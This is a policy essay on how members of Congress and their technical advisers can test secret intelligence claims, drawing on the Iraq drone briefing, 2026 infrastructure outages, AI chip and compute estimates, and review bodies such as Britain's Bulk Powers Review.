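In the autumn of 2002, before Congress voted on authorizing war with Iraq, officials briefed senators in a secure room at the Capitol. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida described the session in a Senate speech on January 28, 2004, *New Information on Iraq's Possession of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He said the briefers told nearly every senator that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and could use drones launched from ships in the Atlantic to deliver them to cities on the East Coast.

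Nelson said that other factors also influenced him, but that the drones had persuaded him of an "imminent peril". He was one of 77 senators who voted for the war resolution. On the day of Nelson's speech, David Kay, who had led the American search for Iraqi weapons, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Nelson concluded from the testimony that Iraq had possessed no chemical or biological weapons, no fleet of drones, and no means of launching drones from ships.

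After the vote, he also learned that the intelligence agencies had been arguing about the drones at the time, and that some had flatly denied the claim. This angered him most. "I wasn't told that," he said. The briefers had presented the claim as fact.

The Air Force, which operated most of the American military's drones, was the main dissenter. It had rejected the assessment from the beginning, according to an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, and analysts at the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency said many of their colleagues agreed with the Air Force. These analysts believed the drones threatened neither the United States nor Iraq's neighbors. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency stood by their claims after the invasion. The Air Force's dissent appears in the agencies' joint written estimate of October 2002, the same month the Senate voted.

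Nelson could not have worked out the range of an Iraqi drone in that room, and probably no adviser could have done it for him in an hour. But he needed no engineering knowledge to understand that the service with the most experience of drones did not believe the story. A dissent shows that competent people saw the same evidence and reached another conclusion, which is a strong reason to ask for the evidence before acting. It isn't proof, since the Air Force might have been wrong and agencies sometimes disagree out of rivalry. A member who hears of a dispute can also ask what would resolve it and how long that would take.

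Almost the whole Senate heard the claim, rather than the few members a restricted briefing would have reached, but the larger audience did not help because the briefers still left out the disagreement. Telling more legislators makes it more likely that one will ask an awkward question, but these senators were all working from the same account.

The government may have disagreed internally in June 2026. Kessler named CAISI as the place where the department assesses models. Yet the department's earlier testing of Fable had reportedly raised no significant concerns, and Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards that officials were alarmed about. CAISI's testers may have changed their minds after reading Amazon's report, senior officials may have overruled them, or nobody may have asked them on June 12. A member would learn something quite different about the order in each case.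 The simplest way to find out would be to ask the testers without the officials who wanted the order in the room. This is more important because there was no interagency review, so departments that didn't have to sign the decision had no occasion to write down their objections.

### Warner's calls about the November outages

Several large computer systems failed within a week in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's email stopped working for many users, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple had outages. The NSA's classified internal network went down on November 17. Many people suspected a cyberattack or out-of-control AI systems. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as claiming "98% certainty this isn't a cyberattack" and a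 Republican senator as saying that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world.

Here officials were playing down a threat, but their claims are just as hard for a legislator to check. Warner, who was about to become chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, spoke to cyber experts at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and concluded that neither a foreign government nor rogue AI was responsible, according to the Virginia public radio station WVTF. He thought AI had caused the trouble indirectly, because AI tools were finding hundreds of possible flaws where organizations used to find one a week or one a month, and staff were rushing to patch systems that weren't designed for such frequent repairs.

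His explanation fits the NSA's outage well. The agency at first mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was more specific, saying that technicians had installed a patch for serious flaws discovered the month before and that some systems did not restart. Both statements can be true, but only Clayton's includes details that an outsider could try to check.

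Several security specialists with no stake in the outages told Reuters that hurried patching was probably a major factor, though they did not claim to know the cause of each failure. The security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

The fit is looser for the other outages. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update, which may or may not have been a security patch. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a fix it had begun installing over the summer. Warner said he had seen no evidence that AI was involved in the FAA's failure, and the transportation secretary still did not know the root cause four days after that failure.

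His three sources had all suffered an outage, and a bank or a spy agency would much rather blame a patch than admit to a break-in. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, noted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that companies were denying a cyberattack while saying that they did not know the cause. "And if you don't know, how do you know it's not a cyberattack?" he asked. Warner had an interest too, since he was proposing a law that would make companies disclose AI risks. Still, three organizations that run separate systems and don't answer to each other are much better evidence than one, especially when their technical accounts differ in detail, because a shared cover story would probably have been more consistent.

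A cluster of outages is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it seems. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many independent failures in so short a time were "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared cause. Whether they were improbable depends on how often such failures normally happen. If the country averaged 1.5 major outages a week (an invented figure), and they occurred independently, the chance of six or more in a given week would be about 0.4 percent. But the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 20 percent, and people would notice that week. A shared cause could also be innocent, such as a wave of hasty patches.

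Warner could make these calls because the outages were public. Members who heard of a similar threat in a restricted briefing could not have telephoned Apple about it. Warner could learn more from the calls by asking each organization when it last changed its system before the failure, why it made the change, and whether undoing it brought the system back. His committee's staff could compare the answers in an afternoon and start by investigating any failure that did not follow a recent change.

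## Claims about computing power

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model, is one of the few things about a secret AI project that outsiders can estimate. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Officials might cite compute to argue that a rival country will soon have a powerful model and that the United States should sabotage the project now. They might also ask Congress to support secret surveillance of a company they say is training a large undeclared model, or of smugglers they say are diverting chips to China.

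Chips can be counted much as missiles can, so claims about computing power sound firmer than "almost all" or "in hours". But a chip count is only one input to an estimate of what somebody might have built, whereas a missile count describes the weapons themselves.

### From chips to compute

The estimate is a multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

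The research institute Epoch AI explains that chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of it. Together, the chips perform 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26, floating-point operations (FLOP).

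Suppose an intelligence agency knows only that the developer has between 50,000 and 150,000 chips and gets between 25 and 50 percent of their peak performance. The number of chips can vary by a factor of three and the percentage by a factor of two, so the agency's highest estimate would be six times its lowest.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of peak | 25% | 40% | 50% |
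| Compute in 90 days | 9.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| Days to reach 3.1 × 10^26 | 288 | 90 | 48 |

The last row matters most to a legislator who is told that a threat is near. The same evidence could support a warning of seven weeks or of more than nine months. The extremes are less likely than the middle because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, an official who gives a single date should be able to say which inputs it depends on.

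The peak speed can mislead too, because a chip works faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI lists the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip as 10^15 operations per second in an 8-bit format and twice that in a 4-bit format. An analyst who uses the 4-bit figure for 8-bit work doubles the estimate. In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods of estimating compute, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's design. When both are possible, a committee can ask whether the two estimates agree.

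### What is visible from outside

Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. Even public satellite images reveal the transmission lines that such a site needs, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper also suggests checking sales records, since even a classified government program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

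*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment, but that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as they get smaller. It also reports that Epoch AI had used public sources to locate only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI was looking for the largest and most visible sites. Spy agencies can also use informants and intercepted messages to find sites.

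A determined government could also try to hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a developer could run the equivalent of 100,000 H100s underwater, but only if it met demanding conditions, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Satellites would be most likely to detect such a site during construction, if they monitored shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Technicians could maintain an underground site much more easily. A member who hears about a hidden data center can therefore ask how its operators power and repair it.

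| Input | Evidence available from outside |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Sales records, satellite images and power supply |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's specifications, once somebody knows which chip it is |
| Length of training | At best, power use over time |
| Share of peak achieved | None. The developer's logs would show it. |
| Purpose | None directly. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. |
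| Algorithms | None, unless the developer publishes them or somebody leaks them |

Even the power supply allows only a rough estimate of the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so 130 megawatts of chips would provide about 2.6 times as much compute if the chips were two years newer.

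Outside methods such as satellite imagery are better at finding an undeclared building than an undeclared training run. If a company trains a secret model in a known data center, a satellite image will look much the same as before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using inspections and suppliers' documents to find undeclared clusters of chips. But an inspector who found only declared chips would still need the company's logs, or an employee willing to talk, to learn what the chips were being used for.

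### Why compute does not settle capability

Two developers can use the same compute and get very different models, because one has better algorithms or training data. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so get more ability from the same chips. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as one criterion for deciding which models count as general-purpose, but it calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission had first proposed a threshold ten times lower.

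Compute figures are more useful for disproving a claim about a model than for proving one. With 1,000 of the same chips instead of 100,000, a developer would need almost 25 years to reach 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a claim that it had finished such a run would be false. But a developer with enough compute for a powerful model may not have one. Proving that it does requires a test of the model under stated conditions, as with Mythos.

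### What DeepSeek spent and what it used

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of a set of models that rivaled some of the best American ones. According to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026), a Russian news report, DeepSeek later said that it had trained R1 for $294,000, mostly on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports in 2022.

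At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, $294,000 buys 147,000 hours, or about three days on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek disclosed for V3, which it had released a month before R1. Two months on the same chips would cost about $6 million. The $294,000 therefore cannot include building a model like V3 from scratch, and it presumably leaves out failed experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. An official who cites it to show that a rival needs hardly any money is counting only the last stage of a much larger project.

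In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to ship to China. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, in the Telegraph India, reports that the official said the chips were at a data center in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of their use. The official would not say how the government knew.

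On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a test of part of this claim. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* relies only on the models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, which DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers generated from a single number, the seed. The pattern also depends on how many processor cores the chip has, and training leaves a few of these numbers almost unchanged. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts to see which would reproduce those few numbers.

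DePue expected the best accidental match among so many attempts to be about 8 sigma (standard deviations) above random variation. The strongest matches for six recent models from four Chinese companies, including two versions of DeepSeek's V4, were between 49 and 1,385 sigma above random variation. All six pointed to Blackwell chips. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers that DePue selected from one version of V4, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

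This is strong evidence that somebody used a Blackwell to create the starting numbers. It is weaker evidence about the months of training that followed, which DeepSeek could have done on other chips. It does not show where the chips were. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies use chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells. The official's claim about Inner Mongolia therefore remains untested, although it matters most to whether anyone broke the export rules. DePue says that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them. As of mid-November, no outside group had repeated all his tests on physical chips.

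Unemployment Labs also used the compute formula to estimate how many chips DeepSeek needed. It multiplied six operations by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and the number of pieces of training text, then divided the total by what one chip could do in two to three months at 35 percent of its peak. For V3 this gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For the larger version of V4, the best estimate was 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. The full range was 750 to 6,000, a factor of eight, even though the researchers had access to the finished model.

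The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would tighten export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The unnamed official had already stated in February, as a fact, that they had. The government may have had good secret evidence then, or the official may have been more confident than the evidence allowed. A member of Congress could have asked what the government had seen in Inner Mongolia and what it had only inferred.

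### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output helps show whether export controls are holding China back. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year. Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell more chips to China, gave the administration a report predicting that Huawei alone would sell a million, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). Nvidia also privately raised Huawei's growing abilities with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Nvidia* (2025).

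Outside estimates have risen. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 Huawei chips for that year, which it called a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. By September 2026, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 was also 800,000.

| Who gave the figure | Chips in 2025 | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick | 200,000 | Advanced chips that China could make |
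| Nvidia | 1 million | AI chips that Huawei would sell |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 800,000 | Huawei's output, on a deliberately generous assumption |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | AI chips that Huawei produced |

Lutnick may have been badly wrong, or he may have been counting different chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor parts from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it from stockpiles and smuggling. If Lutnick meant only chips that China could make entirely by itself, his figure and Epoch AI's could both be reasonable. His would then be a better guide to China's output after the stockpiles run out, while Epoch AI's would better reflect what Chinese data centers already have. A member who heard only "200,000" would have needed to ask whether it included chips with foreign parts.

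Production figures can also mislead because they use different units. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reports a plan to make 600,000 of one chip in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, across all models. That chip contains two processor dies, so someone who confuses dies with chips could overestimate its output by a factor of two.

Nvidia's figure was closer than Lutnick's to Epoch AI's count, but its conclusion was much further off. Nvidia told the government that Huawei had the flexibility to "satisfy global AI chip demand". *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance on paper,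 Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. By that measure, Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate.

Epoch AI's count depends on reported plans more than it may appear. Epoch AI derived its total of 1.5 million chips from the supply of memory, which it considers the main limit on Huawei's production, and noted that the total matched a press report of what Huawei expected to ship. But half of the total is a reported Huawei target of 750,000 chips of one model, which also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, so the match is only partly independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, had forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China's chip factories would stop being the bottleneck. If both firms are right, estimates of Huawei's output based on factory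 capacity alone will be too high.

Some decisions don't depend on settling this. If Huawei made twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, it would still produce less than 8 percent of Nvidia's compute, so Nvidia's warning about the world market would still be wrong. But 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough, on paper, for more than eight clusters of 100,000 H100s. One official could truthfully say that Huawei is far behind Nvidia while another warned that China has enough chips to train a very large model.

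### Chips that may have moved

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them to China, according to Daily Sabah (2026). The allegations are unproven, and CBS News reports that Megaspeed denies violating American export controls.

The Megaspeed case shows the limits of sales records and inspections. In September 2024 an American export control official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that somebody might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. Boxed equipment is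 consistent with both smuggling and slow construction. Inspectors could learn more by recording the serial numbers and returning without warning.

According to Representative Gregory Meeks's account in Daily Sabah, four members of the House questioned Nvidia's chief executive and its general counsel on consecutive days in December 2026, and the two disagreed about who was in charge of export compliance. The members found the disagreement by asking each of them the same question separately, which required no technical knowledge.

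Congressional staff had more difficulty getting information from the intelligence agencies. At a classified briefing on November 24, 2026, related to the Megaspeed investigation, officials reportedly left out their most sensitive information and a classified memo prepared under Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Deutscher (2026), a reporter for the technology site SiliconANGLE, writes that staff of the intelligence committees had requested the memo. CBS News reports that it drew on intercepted communications, so officials may have had a good reason to protect it. Without the memo, the staff could not compare what they heard at the briefing with what officials had told each other.

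Protecting intercepted messages is a much weaker reason to withhold a chip count. The committees could ask how many chips Megaspeed bought, how many of those chips inspectors have since seen running, and when the inspectors last checked. If 15,000 chips were missing (an invented figure), and they had the same peak speed and 40 percent utilization as the chips in the 100,000-chip run, they could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Members would then know roughly how large a training run the missing chips could support, even if nobody could yet tell them where the chips were.

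## What cleared technical advisers would change

Congressional staff at the Megaspeed briefing in November 2026 knew which memo they wanted, but officials reportedly left it out. A cleared technical adviser (a scientist or engineer who works for or advises Congress and does not work for the agency making the claim) might have learned no more than the staff did. Besides skill, an adviser needs evidence that does not come only from the officials making the claim.

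### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose officials tell a member of the Gang of Eight that a foreign government has planted sabotage software in American power stations. Before the briefing, the member would have given such a claim a 30 percent chance of being true. Officials would certainly raise the alarm if it were true. If it were false, they would still raise it 40 percent of the time, because analysts misread evidence and nobody wants to miss an attack. (All the figures are invented.)

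In 1,000 such cases, the threat is real in 300, and officials report all 300. They also report 280 of the 700 false threats. The member hears 580 warnings, of which 300 are true, so a warning raises the chance that the threat is real from 30 percent to about 52 percent.

The member then asks an adviser who can examine the power stations' computers, and who confirms 90 percent of true warnings and 20 percent of false ones. The adviser confirms 270 true warnings and 56 false ones, so a confirmed warning has an 83 percent chance of being true. Of the 254 warnings the adviser does not confirm, only 30, or 12 percent, are true, so either answer could easily change the member's mind about what to do.

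Now suppose an equally skilled adviser sees only the agency's own data. Whatever misled the analysts will probably mislead the adviser too, so suppose the adviser now confirms 70 percent of the false warnings. The adviser then confirms 270 true warnings and 196 false ones, so a confirmation raises the chance that a warning is true only from 52 percent to 58 percent.

This can do real harm if the member does not know where the data came from. A member who wants to be at least two-thirds sure before supporting a counterattack should refuse at 58 percent, but will agree if he thinks the adviser's word raises the chance to 83 percent. A second adviser who studied the same data would add little. If the second adviser had separate evidence and was as reliable as the first, confirmation from both would raise the chance to about 96 percent.

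### Four designs

Congress could get technical help in at least four ways. Each notified member could bring one cleared technologist to the briefing. The committees could keep a standing panel of outside experts who have other jobs and meet when needed. Congress could set up a technical office of its own, as it once did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Or officials could give the committees direct access to the government's test results, and to the models when the claims involve AI, so that members would not depend on anyone's summary.

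| Design | Who appoints the advisers | What they may see | How fast they can answer | Who can shut them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One technologist per notified member | The member | What officials say and show in the briefing | Minutes to days | The president or the briefers |
| Standing outside panel | The committee | The files and systems that agencies open for a study | Months | The agencies, or a committee that stops asking |
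| Congressional technical office | A board of legislators from both parties | The files that agencies release for a study | Weeks for a memo, a year or more for a full study | The agencies, or Congress by cutting the budget |
| Direct access to results or models | Nobody, though the committee needs an engineer to run new tests | Test reports and logs, or the model | Hours to read a report, days or weeks to run tests | The agency or company that holds them |

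The executive branch also issues security clearances, so it can slow down the first three designs without openly refusing anything.

### An expert beside the member

Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, has made the fullest case for the first design. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she argues that congressional leaders have for decades accepted the executive branch's demand that they keep certain secrets from their own staff, even staff with high-level clearances. As a result, Congress has struggled to understand and analyze important programs. She argues on several constitutional grounds that members have a right to share these secrets with their lawyers and other experts. Her main example is Senator Rockefeller, who felt unable to consult anyone about warrantless surveillance.

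According to Point of Order (2011), a blog on congressional law, the word "counsel" in Clark's title means expert advice of any kind. Clark wants the intelligence committees to adopt rules letting their leaders share a restricted briefing with staff when oversight requires it, even if the briefing concerns a covert action. This is practical because a committee can change its rules without the president's signature.

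Clark (2010) gave a further reason in *A New Era of Openness?*, arguing that the Justice Department's legal memos on torture and warrantless surveillance were so plainly inadequate that they could survive only while very few people read them. The same is probably true of some technical claims. The NSA's description of its alert list survived for more than two years among people who had no reason to compare it with the list.

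Point of Order supports Clark's proposal but would treat briefings on intelligence collection and covert action differently. For collection, the leaders could consult designated staff unless officials justified an exception beforehand and the leaders accepted it. Covert actions are often brief and extremely sensitive, so the committees might have to notify the president before telling anyone. If he objected, the chair and the ranking member could overrule him together. This compromise partly addresses the worry about secrecy, but a president who knows that the leaders can overrule him may tell them less.

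A technical expert in the room, such as an engineer, would help legislators most by knowing sooner which questions to ask. *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*, a page by the watchdog group POGO, quotes former Representative Jane Harman's complaint that "You have to play 20 questions" to get information from officials.

But an expert who only listens cannot check the answers. When officials briefed the Gang of Four on the CIA's harsh interrogation of detainees, they let in a few selected staff members, according to Point of Order, and the program continued. The Senate committee's later study, some 6,000 pages long, found that the methods were not an effective way to get accurate information and that the interrogations were far worse than the CIA had told policymakers. *Turf Wars* (Block, 2020) reports that the study took four years and cost $40 million. The staff in the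 early briefings may not have been chosen for their expertise, so this is an imperfect test of Clark's idea. Still, finding out whether the program worked took years of access to the CIA's records, and no adviser could have done it during an hour-long briefing.

### The Senate's Technical Advisory Group

The Senate Intelligence Committee tried the second design in 1997, when it set up a Technical Advisory Group of 22 volunteer experts. The committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1999 for the Intelligence Activities* (1998) describes them as all chosen from the private sector, many having never worked in an intelligence agency. The committee's later report to Congress on its work in 1999 and 2000 describes members from both government and industry, many with extensive experience in intelligence. The membership may have changed, or the committee may have stressed the group's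 independence at first and its experience later.

In 1998 the group reviewed the NSA's current and planned operations and its research. It concluded that, after a decade of falling budgets, the agency had put off modernizing its equipment in order to meet daily demands, and might be unable to adapt to changes in telecommunications. The committee called these findings "extremely disturbing". It made rebuilding the NSA its top priority and moved money to the agency in its next two budget recommendations. In January 2000 the NSA's computers failed, which added urgency to a modernization program that its director had begun two months earlier. The outage fits the group's findings, though a single failure does not prove them.

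The group also found in 1998 that the CIA's spies were slow to adopt new technology. The agency made changes, and two years later the committee sent the group back to see how far those changes had gone. This kind of follow-up is one of the main advantages of a standing panel, because an adviser who attends a single briefing never learns whether the officials did what they promised.

In 1999 the committee asked the group about satellite photography, and the group briefed members that April, less than four months later. It reported that the agencies were collecting far more images than they could process. It also found that they had not analyzed rigorously enough whether small systems, each built for one kind of user, might be cheaper than large ones built for everybody. A committee could use this kind of finding at once, because it identified an analysis the agencies should have done before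 asking for money.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the committee that created the group and wanted to show that it worked. Three of the four reviews described in the report to the U.S. Congress led the group or the committee to seek more money for intelligence technology, which some of the industries that supply such experts would welcome. The group also examined the health of whole agencies, not the claims officials were making to justify a particular secret operation. Testing those claims would have required much more sensitive files and a faster answer.

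The Senate committee had recruited 22 technical experts six years before Rockefeller wrote his letter to Cheney. Even if the group was still meeting in 2003, the secrecy rules would have kept him from asking it about the surveillance program. A panel can't help with a restricted briefing unless the committee also adopts something like Clark's rule.

### Britain's Bulk Powers Review

A British review in 2016 came closer to testing the claims officials make for secret programs. Parliament was considering a surveillance bill, and the opposition wanted an independent assessment of four powers to collect data in bulk. The powers covered intercepted communications, communications records, large databases of personal information, and "equipment interference", which means hacking. The government asked David Anderson, a barrister and its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to carry out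 the assessment.

In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) explains that he needed people who already had the highest security clearance, because getting a new clearance takes about six months, or four if officials hurry. He recruited three. Bob Nowill had been director of technology at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, until 2005. Gordon Meldrum had used the agencies' intelligence as a senior official fighting organized crime. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had represented the interests of suspects in cases based on secret evidence, so she was used to challenging the government's account.

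The team studied about 60 cases supplied by the three British intelligence agencies and read many of the original intelligence reports. It obtained internal documents in which the agencies discussed how useful the powers were. It questioned about 85 officials, including the analysts who had worked on the cases, and asked whether other methods could have produced the same result. It also watched analysts work on current operations and asked them to explain their decisions.

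Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the four powers. Other methods, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous, more intrusive or less effective. He found a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for the fourth, bulk hacking. GCHQ had not yet done any hacking that needed the new power, so its examples were hypothetical. A member of Parliament who heard the agencies defend all four powers together might not have noticed that one had no record of use.

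The review's main weakness is that the agencies chose the cases. Selected cases can show that a power has sometimes produced results nothing else could, but they can't show how often this happens or how many innocent people's records the agencies search for each success. The internal documents partly make up for this, since officials presumably wrote them for colleagues and not for a reviewer. Nowill and Meldrum also asked GCHQ about failed and unproductive hacking operations, which critics outside the government had raised.

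Anderson had concluded before the review that bulk interception of communications was useful against terrorism, which may have made him easier to persuade, although he said he was "not too proud to change my mind". But all three team members agreed with the findings. Cleared reviewers also evidently do not all reach the same answer, since the American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board used broadly similar methods and came to a much less favorable conclusion about telephone records.

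The government announced the review on June 7, and Anderson delivered his report only two months later, on August 7. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), the prime minister could have withheld parts of the report, but the government published it without redactions or a secret annex. The terms of the review left Parliament to decide whether the powers were worth the loss of privacy.

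Anderson's only recommendation was a standing panel of independent academics and industry experts to advise on changing technology and on how the agencies could intrude less on privacy. The new surveillance regulator, rather than the agencies, would appoint the panel. The agencies already had their own scientific advisory councils, but the councils' existence was secret until Anderson asked to disclose it. A panel that answers to an agency can improve the agency's work, but legislators cannot ask for its views if they do not know it exists.

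### Who can close the door

A congressional technical office would have more staff and institutional memory than a panel of volunteers, but it might never get access to the most important files. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, has the same problem. Under a directive from the director of national intelligence, information within the purview of the intelligence committees "generally shall not be made available" to the auditors when they review core intelligence capabilities. In a statement to a House panel, McClanahan (2024) called this reading of the auditors' authority severely restrictive. Officials could easily apply the same reasoning to a new office that served all of Congress.

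It might therefore be better to put the engineers inside the intelligence committees. The Senate committee added auditors to its staff in 1988, partly to review covert actions. In 1999 and 2000 it had three full-time auditors, who examined the operations, spending and plans of one covert action program and found it well managed, according to the report to the U.S. Congress. An engineer could join such a team without any new institution, and a team that small would add few people to those who know a secret.

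Working for a committee does not guarantee access, though. Senate staff studying the CIA's interrogations worked at a CIA facility on a computer the agency had set aside for them. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 920 documents or pages from it without telling the committee. Point of Order's *Chris Donesa on the SSCI/CIA Dispute* recounts that the agency first blamed its computer contractors and then the White House, which denied it. The staff discovered the removals only because they could no longer open files they had seen before.

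House investigators describe similar trouble reviewing an intelligence assessment. They had agreed to work only in a CIA vault. The House Intelligence Committee says they then lost four months because officials would not let them write their report on computers, and that the FBI refused to let them interview some of the analysts involved. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. In the British review, by contrast, the agencies let the team question working analysts and, by early July, had spent about 2,270 staff hours helping it.

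Incentives probably explain much of the difference. The British agencies wanted Parliament to pass the bill, and Anderson told their chiefs at the start that they would need to disclose everything to persuade him. The CIA had nothing to gain from the Senate's study. A committee can create the same incentive by sending in its advisers before it approves the money or legal authority the agency needs.

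### AI as a second layer of secrecy

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks thinks AI will make secret national security decisions harder for legislators to evaluate. Her Just Security essay *The Double Black Box*, based on her book, describes these decisions as a black box because secrecy hides them from most of the people who might check them. Many AI systems are also black boxes, since even their programmers often cannot tell why a system gave a particular answer. When an agency uses such a system in secret, legislators cannot see the decision, and the officials who made it may not fully understand it.

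The NSA could eventually work out how its telephone alert list had gone wrong. But if an AI system picks out possible targets from thousands of hours of drone video, as Deeks says the Pentagon's systems may come to do, nobody may be able to work out why it chose them.

An adviser can still test such a system without knowing how it reaches its results. Engineers can run it on video where they know the answers and count how many threats it misses and how many harmless people it flags. This would settle a claim about the system's accuracy, provided the test video resembled the video it processes in use. A lawyer would still not know why the system flagged one particular man, which may decide whether an attack on him was legal. Direct access to models would therefore open only part of Deeks's second box.

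Just Security carries two of her proposals for Congress: a law on high-risk AI in national security, modeled on the covert action statute, and a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff. The committee could study national security systems and serve Congress as an "in-house think tank". *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reports that her book also calls for a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

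The joint committee would help with expertise, but the covert action statute is a poor model in one respect, because it requires no evidence that an action will work. Under a law that copied it, members would learn that an agency was using a risky AI system, but might never learn the system's error rate. Legislators could easily add a requirement to attach the test results.

Patel, who works on civil liberties and national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, adds that Congress would have to decide which of an AI system's decisions agencies should report. Officials can report a covert action or a cyberattack as a single event, but an AI system that supports commanders in battle may run continuously. She also doubts that members and their staff could evaluate the information. Engineers could help with both problems by proposing, for example, that an agency report whenever a system's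 error rate in monthly tests rises above an agreed level. A member can understand such a report without knowing how the system works.

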